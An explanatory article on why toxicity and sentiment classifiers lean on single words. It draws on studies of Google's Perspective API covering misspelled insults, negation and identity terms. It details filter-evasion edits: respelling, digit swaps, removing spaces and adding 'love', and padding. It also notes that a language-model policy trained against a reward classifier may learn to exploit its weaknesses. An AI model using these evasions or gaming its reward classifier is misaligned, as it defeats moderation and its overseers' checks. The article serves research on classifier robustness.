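# Lexical shortcuts in toxicity and sentiment classifiers

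## How these classifiers work and how a shortcut forms

A toxicity classifier is a program that scores how rude, abusive or hateful a piece of text is, usually on a scale from 0 to 1. A sentiment classifier does the same for how positive or negative the text is. Publishers run toxicity classifiers over reader comments, companies run sentiment classifiers over product reviews, and developers of language models use both to clean training text or grade what a model writes.

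Many of these classifiers rely on lexical shortcuts, which are single words or spellings that correlate with a label in the training data but do not determine it. A classifier can then score a harmless sentence as abusive because it names a minority, or miss an insult because the writer misspelled it.

### From labelled comments to a flag

To build a classifier, developers collect texts and people label them. A learning algorithm then adjusts a model's parameters until its output matches the labels as closely as it can, and whoever deploys the model picks a threshold above which a text counts as toxic (or as positive). Toxicity datasets need raters to label the texts, but sentiment datasets can often use the star ratings that reviewers attach to their own reviews.

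Much of the evidence on toxicity concerns Perspective, a free scoring service that Jigsaw, a unit of Google, opened in 2017. Nieman Lab reported at the launch that Jigsaw was testing it with The New York Times, The Guardian, The Economist and Wikipedia. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as a "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable comment that is likely to make someone leave a ...". The service also returns separate scores for insults, threats, profanity, identity attacks and a few other attributes. Jigsaw's *Supporting Online Conversations at Scale with AI* reports over 1,000 partners, 18 languages and almost two billion calls a day. The daily count is somewhat uncertain, because *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2021 Jigsaw statement for a peak of 500 million. The same paper found 241 papers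 that use or study the service. Perspective will close on 31 December 2026, and Jigsaw will not help users migrate. Its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives the reasons as evolving AI capabilities and lower demand for a standalone tool.

The training labels record raters' opinions. Jigsaw showed each comment in one public data set to between three and ten raters, and some comments to far more, according to VentureBeat's *Jigsaw releases data set to spur development of AI*. If seven out of ten raters call a comment toxic, the model's target for that comment can be 0.7. Hartmann and colleagues point out that the public definition of toxicity covers only comments that are both rude and likely to drive people away, while the rating scheme let raters apply the label if a comment met either condition.

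Conversation AI, the research project behind Perspective, described its first model as scoring text by its similarity to comments that people had called toxic. According to the documentation of R's *perspective package*, one production model was a convolutional network, which combines the vectors of neighbouring words. In *A New Generation of Perspective API*, Lees, Sorensen and colleagues (2022) describe its successor, a transformer that reads raw bytes instead of words from a fixed list, partly so that it can process misspellings and emojis missing from such a list. They pretrained it on web text and a corpus of about 4.6 billion comments and messages, then trained it on 38 million records labelled by human raters. A linear layer at the top turns the network's internal representation into one number between 0 and 1.

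Lees and colleagues call that number a toxicity probability. Hartmann and colleagues object that it does not match any real-world rate, because Jigsaw normalised the scores against a data set that was half toxic, unlike any real comment section.

Someone still has to choose the score above which a comment is treated as toxic. Coral Project's *Toxic Comments* documents a default threshold of 0.8 in Talk, the project's commenting software. A commenter whose text scores above 0.8 gets a warning and a chance to rewrite it. If the new version still scores too high, it goes to a moderator instead of being published.

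Any threshold trades missed harmful texts against wrongly flagged harmless ones. In an invented set of 1,000 comments, 100 are abusive and 900 are harmless, and a classifier flags 70 of the abusive ones and 45 of the harmless ones. Its false negative rate, the share of harmful texts that it passes, is 30/100, or 30%. Its false positive rate, the share of harmless texts that it flags, is 45/900, or 5%. If 50 of the harmless comments mention a religious or sexual minority, and 20 of the 45 wrong flags fall on them, the false positive rate is 40% for those comments and about 3% for the other 850. Overall accuracy is high, at 92.5%, but does not reflect this difference.

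### How a word gets its weight

The simplest classifier that can do this job adds up one number per word. Write $T$ for toxic, $N$ for not toxic, and $w_1, \dots, w_n$ for the words of a comment. Suppose that words occur independently of each other once the label is fixed (they don't, but the assumption keeps the arithmetic transparent). Bayes' rule then gives

$$\frac{P(T \mid w_1,\dots,w_n)}{P(N \mid w_1,\dots,w_n)} = \frac{P(T)}{P(N)} \prod_i \frac{P(w_i \mid T)}{P(w_i \mid N)}$$

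Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum: the base log-odds of toxicity, plus one term for each word. Bayes' rule for a single word rewrites that term as something one can count in the training data:

$$\log\frac{P(w \mid T)}{P(w \mid N)} = \log\frac{P(T \mid w)}{P(N \mid w)} - \log\frac{P(T)}{P(N)}$$

A word's weight is the log-odds of the toxic label among texts that contain the word, minus the log-odds of that label among all texts, and the calculation doesn't use the word's meaning.

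Suppose, for illustration, that 10% of the training comments are labeled toxic, so the base log-odds are ln(0.1/0.9), about −2.20. Suppose also that a group's name appears mostly in quarrels, so 60% of the comments containing it are labeled toxic. Those comments have log-odds of 0.41, which gives the name a weight of 2.60. A neutral sentence containing the name, whose other words all have zero weight, gets a toxicity probability of 0.6. Adding a harmless word with a 30% toxic rate (weight 1.35) raises the probability to 0.85, above the default threshold in Talk, though the sentence contains no abuse.

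When a classifier scores a comment by adding up a weight for each word, an insult in a spelling that never occurred in the training data has no weight and adds nothing to the score. The word "not" cannot cancel "stupid" either, because the sum has no term for the pair. If 90% of comments with "stupid" are toxic, "you are not stupid" scores about 0.9. A strongly negative weight on "not" would fix that sentence, but it would also lower the score of every real insult that contains "not". Logistic regression, the usual way to fit such a sum, estimates all the weights together, so words that often occur together share the weight, but it still has no term for the pair.

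Where does the skew in the counts come from? Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, give a small model. Start from a world in which "amazing" appears equally often in positive and in negative reviews. The person assembling the data throws back a negative review containing the word with probability $r$ and draws again. Among texts with the word, positives keep their share of ½ and negatives shrink to (1 − r)/2, so the proportion of positives becomes

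$$P(\text{positive} \mid \text{amazing}) = \frac{1}{2 - r}$$

This is 0.5 when $r = 0$, two thirds when $r = 0.5$, and close to 1 when $r$ is close to 1. Gardner and colleagues offer this way of building a data set as an approximation of the effects of priming, social bias and habits of speech, and don't claim that anyone actually uses it.

Collecting more data from the same source does not remove the skew. The expected proportion stays at 1/(2 − r), and only the noise around it shrinks. With $r = 0.1$, the proportion is 52.6%. One could not distinguish that from chance with a hundred occurrences of the word (a z-statistic of about 0.5), but with ten thousand there would be very little doubt (about 5.3). More data therefore lets a learning algorithm detect the skew more reliably.

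### Neural networks and held-out tests

A neural network can represent "not stupid" as a unit instead of only adding up word weights, but its training objective is the same. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is −log $q$ when the model gives probability $q$ to the correct label. A model that ignores the text can get its average loss down to the entropy of the labels, $H(Y)$. A model that uses only the presence or absence of one word can get down to $H(Y \mid X_w)$. The difference is the mutual information between word and label, which is positive whenever texts with the word have a different toxic rate from texts without it. So any model that can detect the word can lower its loss by using it, unless other features it already uses carry the same information. Learning the exceptions lowers the loss only on texts where context overturns the word. If those make up 5% of the examples with that word,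 the network can get most of the reduction in loss before it learns any grammar.

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) make the general point in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* that training a model only to tell classes apart favours any feature that is enough to separate them in the given data. In their toy example, a small fully connected network was trained to classify pictures of stars and moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network classified new pictures with the same layout well, but did no better than guessing when the shapes were in other positions, because it had learned to rely on location and not, as a person would, on shape.

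A shortcut is a decision rule that works on test data from the same distribution as the training data but fails on data that differ systematically. Developers usually split one collection at random into a training set and a test set, so a word associated with a label in the first is also associated with it in the second, and relying on the shortcut raises the test score. In *Pinpointing the Bias*, Google describes how this happened with its toxicity model, Perspective. The model did well on its test set, and the team had audited the raters' labels, yet users found false positives on comments with identity terms (words that name a social group). A second audit traced the problem to how the training comments with such terms were distributed between the labels.

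Gardner and colleagues found direct evidence that neural models learn to associate single words with labels. They gave one-word inputs to transformers that others had fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and compared the 50 words most strongly tied to a label with the 50 least tied. A model fine-tuned on SNLI, a large data set for this task, gave the label a probability 7.9 to 14.7 percentage points higher for the strongly tied words, depending on the label. The gap was 2.2 points for a model fine-tuned on a far smaller data set. One-word inputs are unnatural, as Gardner and colleagues concede, so the test measures a tendency that may not carry over to full sentences.

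In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) trained two widely used text encoders, BERT and RoBERTa, on about 269,000 items from Civil Comments, a public collection of real reader comments. They used a language model to suggest surface patterns, kept those statistically tied to a label, and then used a language model to rewrite comments so that a pattern was removed but the meaning stayed the same. Ten patterns passed the statistical filter, six of which contained identity terms. Removing the patterns lowered the probability of the associated label in both networks, though the edits often removed several at once, so the effect of any single pattern may be smaller. BERT's average accuracy was 92.6%, but it fell to 59.0% in the worst of 16 subgroups, each combining a label (toxic or non-toxic) with one of eight identity groups. RoBERTa's worst-subgroup accuracy was lower, at 55.7%, despite its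 stronger pretraining.

A correlation in the data does not prove that a model uses it. Ravuru and Srivastava found a word pattern in a sentence-entailment task that multiplied the odds of one label by ten, but neither network they tested met their criterion for relying on it.

### Irrelevant words and insufficient words

Gardner and colleagues call every correlation between a single word and a label spurious in tasks that require understanding language. That includes "amazing", since a competent reader knows it can occur in a sarcastic or negated sentence. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, disagrees. Both "pizza" and "amazing" may correlate with praise, but "the pizza was amazing" is still praise if "pizza" is changed to "movie", and no longer praise if "amazing" is changed to "greasy". He also uses a toy grammar to show that words correlate with labels even when nobody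 has biased the data. For no word to be informative, reviewers would have to use negation exactly half of the time in both praise and complaint. Real reviewers don't, so finding the dangerous correlations takes knowledge of the task as well as statistics.

Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, turn the contrast into two probabilities. Let $Y(\cdot)$ be the label a text would have after a change to one word:

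$$PN = P\big(Y(X \neq w) \neq y \mid X = w,\ Y = y\big)$$
$$PS = P\big(Y(X = w) = y \mid X \neq w,\ Y \neq y\big)$$

The probability of necessity, $PN$, is the chance that a text containing the word loses its label when the word is replaced with another that fits. The probability of sufficiency, $PS$, is the chance that putting the word into a text produces the label. A film's title has low $PN$ and low $PS$, so it is irrelevant to sentiment. "Not" is often necessary but rarely sufficient, because a reader needs it to judge the sentiment but can't judge from that word alone. "Stupid" plays a similar role in toxicity, since it matters to the label but a "not" before it can reverse its effect. Unlike Gardner and colleagues, Joshi and colleagues hold that a good model should depend on such words, and that the fault lies in ignoring the rest of the sentence.

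Group names should be mostly irrelevant to the label, since a neutral sentence should stay neutral whichever group it names. But "get rid of the ..." is hateful when followed by the name of a people and harmless when followed by "wasps", so a classifier that ignores identity terms altogether will probably miss some attacks. A result from Ravuru and Srivastava fits this. Under one debiasing method, using the patterns they had discovered instead of a list of insult words gave fewer false positives but more false negatives on comments about each of the eight identity groups.

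A tester can easily check an irrelevant word by swapping it and seeing whether the score changes. Swapping an insufficient word should change the score, so the tester has to keep the word and change the text around it, which introduces new words and grammar. Joshi and colleagues show how much the result depends on the choice of surrounding text. They use a shortcut from the entailment task, where a model answers "follows" whenever two sentences share most of their words. Among high-overlap pairs that should be rejected, RoBERTa-large rejected 93.6% of those from its own benchmark's development data, but 56.2% of those from HANS, a challenge set with many passives and hedging adverbs.

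BERT relied on none of the 13 word patterns that *UNMASK* could test on two sets of film reviews, according to the paper's rewriting test. Ravuru and Srivastava expected this, because people use sentiment words to express sentiment. But their rewrites preserve the label, so the result doesn't show whether BERT would classify "not brilliant" correctly.

### Three ways to probe a classifier

The least invasive way to probe a classifier is to edit its input. A researcher makes a small change, called a perturbation, that should either leave the score unchanged (swapping in another group's name, misspelling a word, adding an irrelevant word) or change it (adding "not"). These edits are easy to make and interpret, but each one only tests for a shortcut that someone already suspected.

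A search for the input with the most extreme score is less tied to the researcher's guesses. Words are discrete, so one can't slide along a slope from one to the next, but the derivative of the score $s$ with respect to a word's vector $e_w$ gives a rough forecast of what each replacement $w'$ would do:

$$\Delta s \approx (e_{w'} - e_w)^\top \nabla_{e_w} s$$

Gradient-guided search tests the word replacements predicted to move the score furthest, keeps the one that actually moves it furthest, and repeats. When run over many texts at once, the search can find a trigger, a short word sequence that makes the classifier give the same label to almost any text it is added to. The output is good evidence about what raises the score, but it is often gibberish that no commenter would type, which makes it weaker evidence about everyday errors.

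Training a language model against a classifier's score puts the most pressure on the classifier. The language model, called the policy, writes texts, and a fixed classifier, called the reward classifier, scores them. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the policy so that high-scoring texts become more likely. Because the policy starts out writing fluent prose and can try a very large number of texts, it may find readable texts that exploit the classifier's weaknesses.

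Chatbot training more often uses a reward model. People compare two answers to the same prompt, and the model learns a number $r$ for each answer such that

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Only differences between a reward model's scores matter, so a score has no natural zero and no ceiling at 1. It stands for overall preference, whereas a reward classifier's score stands for one property, such as toxicity or cheerfulness. The difference $r_A - r_B$ is again a log-odds. Using a surface feature that is more common in preferred answers than in rejected ones can lower the training loss, even if no one preferred the answers because of it. Ravuru and Srivastava ran their pattern search on RewardBench2, a benchmark of human preferences, and found that length, formatting and stock phrases predicted which answer was preferred. In the safety portion, an apologetic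 refusal was the strongest cue, with an odds ratio of 161. They did not test any reward model on these patterns, so their results show only that the data contains an opportunity for a shortcut.

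## Misspelled insults and Perspective, 2017 to 2025

When Jigsaw opened Perspective in 2017, its website let anyone type in a sentence and see the toxicity score. Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues (2017) used that page on 24 February to test whether small edits could keep the model from detecting an insult, and reported the results in *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments*. They had black-box access, meaning they could submit text and read the score but could not see the model or its training data.

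They took nine insulting sentences from the site's own examples on climate change, Brexit and the US election. In one test they respelled the insulting words by doubling a letter, swapping two letters, putting a dot inside the word or spacing its letters out. In the other they kept the spelling and negated the insult, usually by adding "not". Four of the nine sentences show the pattern:

| Sentence | Original | Insult respelled | "Not" added |
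|---|---|---|---|
| A comment on climate change ending "you're an idiot" | 84% | 20% ("idiiot") | 73% |
| "They're stupid, it's getting warmer, we should enjoy it while it lasts" | 86% | 2% ("st.upid") | 74% |
| "They are stupid and ignorant with no class" | 91% | 11% ("st.upid", "ig.norant") | 84% |
| "It's stupid and wrong" | 89% | 17% ("stuipd") | 83% |

The average score for the nine sentences was 85%. Respelling the insults lowered it to 14%, while negating them lowered it only to 76%. A human reader would expect roughly the opposite, since "st.upid" is still an insult and "it's not stupid" hardly is one.

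In log-odds, adding a single "not" to eight of the sentences lowered their scores by between 0.5 and 0.8, whichever insult followed. Respelling lowered them by between 2.9 and 5.7. A sum of word weights would produce a small, nearly constant effect like that of "not". The ninth sentence doesn't fit a strict sum, because Hosseini and colleagues added four "nots" to it and removed one, but its log-odds fell by only 0.3.

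The respelling test would be much weaker evidence of a shortcut without the negation test. A model that interprets sentences correctly could still fail to recognize "st.upid" as a word, which would be a gap in its vocabulary rather than a shortcut. The negated sentences contain only ordinary words, so a vocabulary gap can't explain their scores.

Hosseini and colleagues also noticed that an edit that kept Perspective from recognizing a word in one sentence was likely to work in others, which suggests that the effect depended on the word rather than the sentence. Most misspelled or random words scored 34% by themselves. That looks like a default for strings that weren't in the model's training data, though nobody outside Jigsaw could check.

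This small experiment used nine hand-picked sentences on one day with one version of the model. The paper includes only successful respellings, found by trying edits until the score dropped. It omits the number of failures, and the model was somewhat robust to random misspellings. No raters judged the negated sentences, so there are no human ratings to compare with their scores. Some of these sentences are also poor tests. For example, "They are not stupid and ignorant with no class" can still be read as calling people ignorant.

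### Words, letters and spaces

Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues (2018), in *All You Need is "Love"*, ran a larger test on models they could retrain and inspect. They rebuilt seven hate speech detectors from four earlier papers. Five took words as input and were trained on tweets. The other two took sequences of one to five characters (character n-grams) and were trained on Wikipedia comments that raters had labelled for personal attacks.

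A program then made six kinds of edit to the hateful texts in each test set. The table gives three detectors' F1 scores on the hateful class. F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of flagged texts that are hateful and the share of hateful texts that the detector flags. A perfect detector scores 1, and one that finds no hateful texts scores 0. The LSTM is a neural network that reads a text one word at a time.

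| Edit to the hateful texts | Logistic regression on characters | LSTM on words | Logistic regression on words |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Two inner letters of a word swapped | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Letters replaced by similar digits | 0.61 | 0.19 | 0.04 |
| A space put inside words | 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| All spaces removed | 0.54 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Common English words appended | 0.48 | 0.27 | 0.48 |
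| Words from harmless training texts appended | 0.47 | 0.15 | 0.45 |

A word-based model typically replaces any word outside its fixed vocabulary with a single "unknown" token. A misspelled insult therefore becomes the same token as a rare surname, and an insult with a space inside it becomes two unknown tokens. Removing every space from a comment turns the whole comment into one unknown token. All comments altered this way become identical inputs, and their classification depends on which class the unknown token was associated with in training.

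Gröndahl and colleagues found that this placeholder can also make a detector look good. One of their networks correctly passed 89% of tweets that were offensive but not hateful, while the other two-class models in that test passed 40% or less. On average, over 40% of the words in a tweet from that set were missing from the network's vocabulary, and it had learned to associate unknown words with harmless text.

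Character models lose less because an edit leaves most short runs of letters intact. The word "idiot" contains 14 distinct runs of one to five letters, and ten of them also occur in "idiiot". The four that disappear are "dio", "idio", "diot" and "idiot". These longer runs are presumably the most specific to the insult, which would explain why the character models still got worse when letters were moved. Adding a space did not hurt them, but removing all spaces did, probably because it deletes every run that marks the beginning or end of a word.

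Appending words, which involves no misspelling, was the most damaging edit for the character models. Suppose a classifier adds up word weights, the base rate of toxic comments is 10%, and a short comment with one insult scores 0.9. Appending ten words that each have a 7% toxic rate in training adds about −0.39 per word to the log-odds, which lowers the score to 0.15 although the insult is still there. Gröndahl and colleagues describe this as classifying a text by how prevalent hateful material is in it, when the task is to detect whether any is present. Adding hateful material to a harmless text makes it hateful, but a hateful text stays hateful when harmless material is added, and ordinary classification doesn't represent this asymmetry.

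Appended words barely affected the word-based logistic regression, which sorted tweets into hateful, offensive and ordinary. Most of its training tweets were offensive, and everyday words did not make the label "offensive" more likely, so adding them did not move hateful tweets into that class.

The attack in the paper's title removed all spaces and added the single word "love". It lowered the F1 of the word-based models to 0.01 or less, and that of the two character models from 0.75 to 0.52 and 0.55. On Perspective, it brought all nine of the 2017 sentences below 0.40, the service's limit at the time for "unlikely to be considered toxic". Conversely, adding a common swear word before "great" raised the score of "You are great" from 0.03 to 0.82. Whether the higher score is an error depends on the definition of toxicity, and Perspective's includes rudeness. But the sentence is a compliment,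 and it scored about as high as some of the insults in the 2017 test.

When Gröndahl and colleagues trained four architectures on the same Wikipedia data, the scores (averaged over both classes) ranged only from 0.85 to 0.87, with logistic regression on characters in the middle. They infer that the neural networks had learned features similar to simple n-grams. Similar test scores are weak support for that, since two models can reach the same accuracy in different ways. I put more weight on the spelling edits, because if the LSTM had used the rest of the sentence to work out a misspelled insult, its score should not have fallen as far as it did when two letters were swapped.

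### Repairing the spelling

By 2018 Perspective had changed. When Gröndahl and colleagues resubmitted the respelled sentences from 2017, the average score had risen from 14% to 72%. "Idiiot" no longer hid the insult in the climate comment, whose score rose from 20% to 94%. Other scores recovered only partly; the sentence with "st.upid" and "ig.norant", for example, went from 11% to 53%. Only three of the nine sentences would have triggered a warning at Talk's default threshold of 80%.

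A filter can correct misspelled insults before the text reaches the classifier. Rodriguez and Rojas-Galeano (2018), in *Shielding Google's language toxicity model against adversarial attacks*, took 24 toxic comments from the Perspective website and generated 1,000 distorted versions of each, at two levels of corruption. Perspective's average score fell below 0.5 for 18 of the 24 comments at the lower level and for 22 at the higher one. Their filter searched each text for approximate matches to a list of toxic words, restored the plain spelling and passed the result to Perspective. With the filter, average scores were within 0.03 of the original for 21 comments at the lower level and 20 at the higher one, but processing took roughly twice as long.

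The test favours the filter, though, because Rodriguez and Rojas-Galeano built the word list from the same 24 comments and distorted the words with the scheme that the filter's matching method already covered. The filter would not have corrected an insult missing from the list.

Adversarial training changes the training data rather than the input. Gröndahl and colleagues added an edited copy of every training text, with its original label, and retrained each detector. The LSTM's F1 rose from 0.40 to 0.66 on texts with swapped letters, and from 0.19 to 0.71 on texts with digits, slightly above its score on clean text. On swapped letters, a spell-checker did about as well as retraining for the LSTM (0.67), but for another network it reached only 0.43, compared with 0.61 for retraining.

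Retraining barely helped word-based models when all spaces were removed, because each run-together comment is a new string that matches no earlier example. For character models, developers can simply remove the spaces from both the training and test texts. F1 then stays at 0.72 to 0.74, and edits to spacing have no effect. Hosseini and colleagues had already doubted that anyone could train on every variant of every word, and had warned that a spell-checker might raise false alarms.

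A third repair is to change what the model reads. Lees and colleagues tested their byte-level transformer on Civil Comments after replacing 0 to 50% of the letters with look-alike characters. They measured AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random toxic comment above a random harmless one. All the models scored about the same on clean text and declined as the replacement rate rose, but the byte-level model scored highest at every rate above zero. After further training on text with 30% of its letters replaced, it recovered fully, to an AUC of 86.0 out of 100. mT5-small, a comparison model that reads word pieces, recovered to 84.5, about two points below its score on clean text.

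This model can't have caused the improvement that Gröndahl and colleagues saw in 2018, because Jigsaw didn't launch it until December 2021, and then only for ten languages other than English. English users could try it under an experimental label, but the standard English score still came from an older model. Lees and colleagues planned to move the remaining languages to it later.

In the latest published retest of the 2017 edits, *All You Need is "Leet"*, Kahu and Ahuja (2025) report in one sentence, without giving figures, that the respelled sentences now receive high toxicity scores. The retest is probably from 2019, which would put it before the byte-level model. The paper describes a class project, its newest references are from 2019, and one of them has an access date of 1 May 2019. Kahu and Ahuja also found that Perspective at that time was still vulnerable to other edits to spelling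 and spacing, which moved between 31% and 80% of their test tweets out of the toxic range.

### What happened to "not"

Perspective's handling of negation improved much more slowly. Rodriguez and Rojas-Galeano found that the scores of negated insults drifted down between February and September 2017 but generally stayed above 50%. For example, "If they voted for Hilary they are NOT idiots" scored 86%. Cutting the last two words left an ungrammatical fragment that scored 25%, and replacing them with "clever" gave 24%. The model scored "not idiots" almost as if it were "idiots".

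In *Not-in-Perspective*, Alexiou and Mertoguno (2026) repeated the 2017 negation test, probably around 2022, since they last consulted their web sources in April of that year. The climate comment scored 0.95 with "you are an idiot" and 0.80 with "you are not an idiot". Adding "not" lowered the log-odds by 1.6, compared with 0.7 in 2017, so the model had become more sensitive to the word. The negated comment still scored well above the paper's cut-off of 0.5.

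They also trained two networks on Jigsaw data. When they added "not" to the same comment, the score from one network, built on BERT, fell from 0.86 to 0.81, while the other's rose from 0.66 to 0.75. Both networks missed several of the plain insults among the nine original sentences, so this is weak evidence, but the results suggest that the problem was not limited to Perspective.

For a larger test, Alexiou and Mertoguno used a program to insert "not" before the most toxic words in 800 comments from Jigsaw's data. Perspective rated only 0.3% of the edited comments non-toxic. That figure overstates the failure, because many of the edited comments may well have deserved a high toxicity score. The program often put "not" where nobody would write it, and it left other abusive words in some comments without negating them.

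Their proposed repair applies a logical rule to the classifier's scores. It splits a comment into segments, and where a segment contains "not" and scores $s$ above 0.5, it replaces that score with $1 - s$. It then averages the segment scores, weighted by word count. This lowered the negated climate comment's score to about 0.11, and the method classed 82% to 87% of the 800 comments as non-toxic. But averaging without any reversal already lowered the climate comment's score to 0.20, so most of the fall came from diluting the insult with the harmless words around it. All 800 comments also counted as non-toxic, so a program that passed everything would have got a perfect result, and the test doesn't show whether the rule would let real insults through.

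### A symptom or the shortcut

Correcting the spelling helps the classifier find the insulting word but doesn't change how it scores that word. A spelling filter would change "they are not st.upid" to "they are not stupid" and probably raise the score of a harmless sentence. Spelling correction therefore reduces false negatives on disguised insults but not false positives on negated ones. Models that read characters or bytes have the same limitation, because recognising a word in more spellings doesn't by itself teach a model how the surrounding sentence changes the word's meaning.

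Catching misspelled insults was still useful, even though it treated only a symptom, because people do disguise words to get past filters. The size of the benefit is less certain. Misspellings account for only a small share of the misses in a recent audit of five commercial moderation services, and programs can now search for misspellings that evade a filter, so people no longer need to find them by hand.

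Adversarial training against appended words comes closer to addressing the cause. When the training data contains hateful texts padded with everyday words, those words become weaker evidence of harmlessness, so relying on them lowers a model's loss less. This training raised the LSTM's F1 on texts padded with words from the harmless class from 0.15 to 0.69, almost its score on unedited text. But the F1 of the word-based logistic regression, which had held up against padding, fell from 0.45 to 0.30 after the same training.

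The equivalent for negation would be a large set of naturally written sentences in which people deny an insult, with raters labelling the harmless ones as harmless. Alexiou and Mertoguno argue that covering negation this way would inflate the training set and might make the network worse, but they did not try it. Their method for producing test sentences shows part of the difficulty. A program that inserts "not" before an insult mostly produces sentences that no one would write, and a model could learn to recognise those without learning what "not" means.

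## Neutral sentences that name a group

Early toxicity models gave a high score to "I am a gay man", which, unlike a negated or misspelled insult, contains no insult at all. In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (2017), Dixon, Li and colleagues, all at Jigsaw, traced that score to the training data and tried to correct it.

Their classifier was a convolutional network, which they trained on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia talk pages, where editors discuss articles. Raters had marked each comment as toxic or non-toxic. Dixon and colleagues listed 51 identity terms and counted how often each appeared in toxic comments and in comments overall. "Gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. The paper gives the base rate of toxicity for its held-out test comments, which came from the same collection, as 9.6%. Bayes' rule turns these figures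 into the chance that a comment with the word is toxic:

$$P(T \mid \text{gay}) = \frac{P(\text{gay} \mid T)\,P(T)}{P(\text{gay})} = \frac{0.03 \times 0.096}{0.005} \approx 0.58$$

The same calculation for some of the other terms gives a wide range:

| Term | Share of toxic comments with the term | Share of all comments with the term | Chance that a comment with the term is toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
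| gay | 3% | 0.50% | 58% |
| queer | 0.30% | 0.06% | 48% |
| homosexual | 0.80% | 0.20% | 38% |
| lesbian | 0.10% | 0.04% | 24% |
| muslim | 0.20% | 0.10% | 19% |
| white | 0.90% | 0.70% | 12% |
| black | 0.70% | 0.60% | 11% |
| heterosexual | 0.02% | 0.03% | 6% |

A classifier that adds up word weights would therefore give an otherwise neutral sentence containing "gay" a score of 0.58. The last column is approximate because the paper rounds its percentages and some terms are rare. About 640 training comments contained "gay", but only about 40 contained "heterosexual".

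A convolutional network can use context, so it could have learned to distinguish insults containing "gay" from harmless uses of the word. Dixon and colleagues argue that the training data contained too few harmless uses for errors on them to matter during training. Toxic comments also tend to be short, which makes the network more likely to misclassify a five-word sentence like "I am a gay man" as toxic.

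### Adding harmless text

To measure the problem, Dixon and colleagues generated 77,000 test sentences by putting identity terms into templates. Half were harmless, such as "I am a ... person, ask me anything", and half were toxic, such as "I hate all ...". Because every term goes into the same sentences, any difference in error rates between terms comes from the terms themselves. They added up these differences across the set $I$ of identity terms:

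$$\sum_{t \in I} \left| FPR - FPR_t \right|$$

$FPR$ is the false positive rate on all test sentences, and $FPR_t$ is the rate on those containing term $t$. They calculated the same sum for false negatives.

To correct this, they added harmless text containing the overrepresented terms until each term's toxic share matched the base rate, treating short and long comments separately. Harmless comments with these terms were scarce, so they used 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles. They checked a sample of 1,000 and found 99.5% harmless. By the figures above, "gay" alone would need about 3,200 extra texts. They also trained a control model with 4,620 random article passages added, to test whether any additional text would have helped. They trained each version ten times.

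| Measure | Original data | Random text added | Balancing text added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of false positive differences | 74.1 | 77.7 | 52.9 |
| Sum of false negative differences | 36.7 | 36.9 | 30.7 |
| AUC on ordinary comments | 0.960 | 0.957 | 0.959 |

The sums presumably cover all ten training runs, because 51 rates cannot differ from the overall rate by more than 51 in total. If so, balancing cut the average gap in false positive rates by just under a third, from about 15 percentage points to about 10, with almost no loss in overall performance. The control shows that the choice of text mattered.

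One possible reason so much of the problem remained after the counts were balanced is that encyclopedia articles don't read like comments. A network could learn that "gay" is harmless in encyclopedic prose and still score it much as before in a short first-person sentence.

### Comparing a group with everyone else

Error rates depend on the threshold, which varies from site to site. Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, therefore used AUC, which depends only on how a model ranks comments. They calculated it three times for each identity group, each time changing whether the harmless and the toxic comments came from the group's subset or from the "background", meaning all comments outside that subset.

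| Measure | Harmless comments from | Toxic comments from | What a low value indicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subgroup AUC | the group's subset | the group's subset | The model can't tell abuse from harmless talk when the group comes up |
| BPSN AUC (background positive, subgroup negative) | the group's subset | the background | Harmless comments about the group outscore abuse elsewhere, so false positives are likely |
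| BNSP AUC (background negative, subgroup positive) | the background | the group's subset | Abuse mentioning the group scores below harmless comments elsewhere, so false negatives are likely |

Suppose a model scores harmless comments 0.1 and toxic ones 0.7, but scores them 0.8 and 0.95 when they name a certain group. Subgroup AUC is a perfect 1, because among comments that name the group, toxic ones still score higher than harmless ones. BNSP AUC is also 1. BPSN AUC is 0, because every harmless comment that names the group scores higher than every toxic comment that doesn't, so no single threshold works for both sets of comments.

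Perspective's first public model came close to this pattern. On the template sentences, its subgroup AUC for "homosexual" was 0.98, but its BPSN AUC was 0.43, so a harmless sentence with that word was more likely than not to get a higher toxicity score than a toxic sentence about another group. In the sixth version, which Jigsaw trained with the balancing method, the BPSN AUC rose to 0.91 for "homosexual", from 0.57 to 0.84 for "gay", and from 0.67 to 0.98 for "lesbian".

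The improvement was narrower on real comments. Borkan and colleagues had raters mark which identities were mentioned in 450,000 comments from the collection now known as Civil Comments. The sixth version did better for most groups on comments under 100 characters, where Jigsaw had added most of the balancing text, but the two versions scored about the same on comments of all lengths. Jigsaw had added no text for some groups, including Black and Asian people, and the scores for comments about Black and Asian people did not improve even among short comments.

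### A correlation that is true of the data

In Borkan and colleagues' data, 28.4% of the comments that mention homosexuality are toxic, compared with 8.0% of all comments. One could therefore argue that a classifier is not making an error when it raises the score of a comment containing "gay", since the word is associated with toxicity in online comments. If the rest of the comment were illegible, 28% would be a better estimate than 8% of the probability that it is toxic.

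The classifier should estimate the probability that a comment is toxic given its whole text, and for "I am a gay man" that probability is close to zero. The label depends on what a comment says about the group. The group's name predicts the label only because many people in these forums say abusive things about that group, and flagging comments for the mention alone would be wrong for 72% of the comments about homosexuality.

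The correlation also varies between sites. It was 58% for the word "gay" on Wikipedia talk pages and 28% for the topic of homosexuality in Civil Comments. It would presumably be far lower on a forum run by gay people. A weight that was accurate on one site can be badly wrong on another, even if prediction is the only goal.

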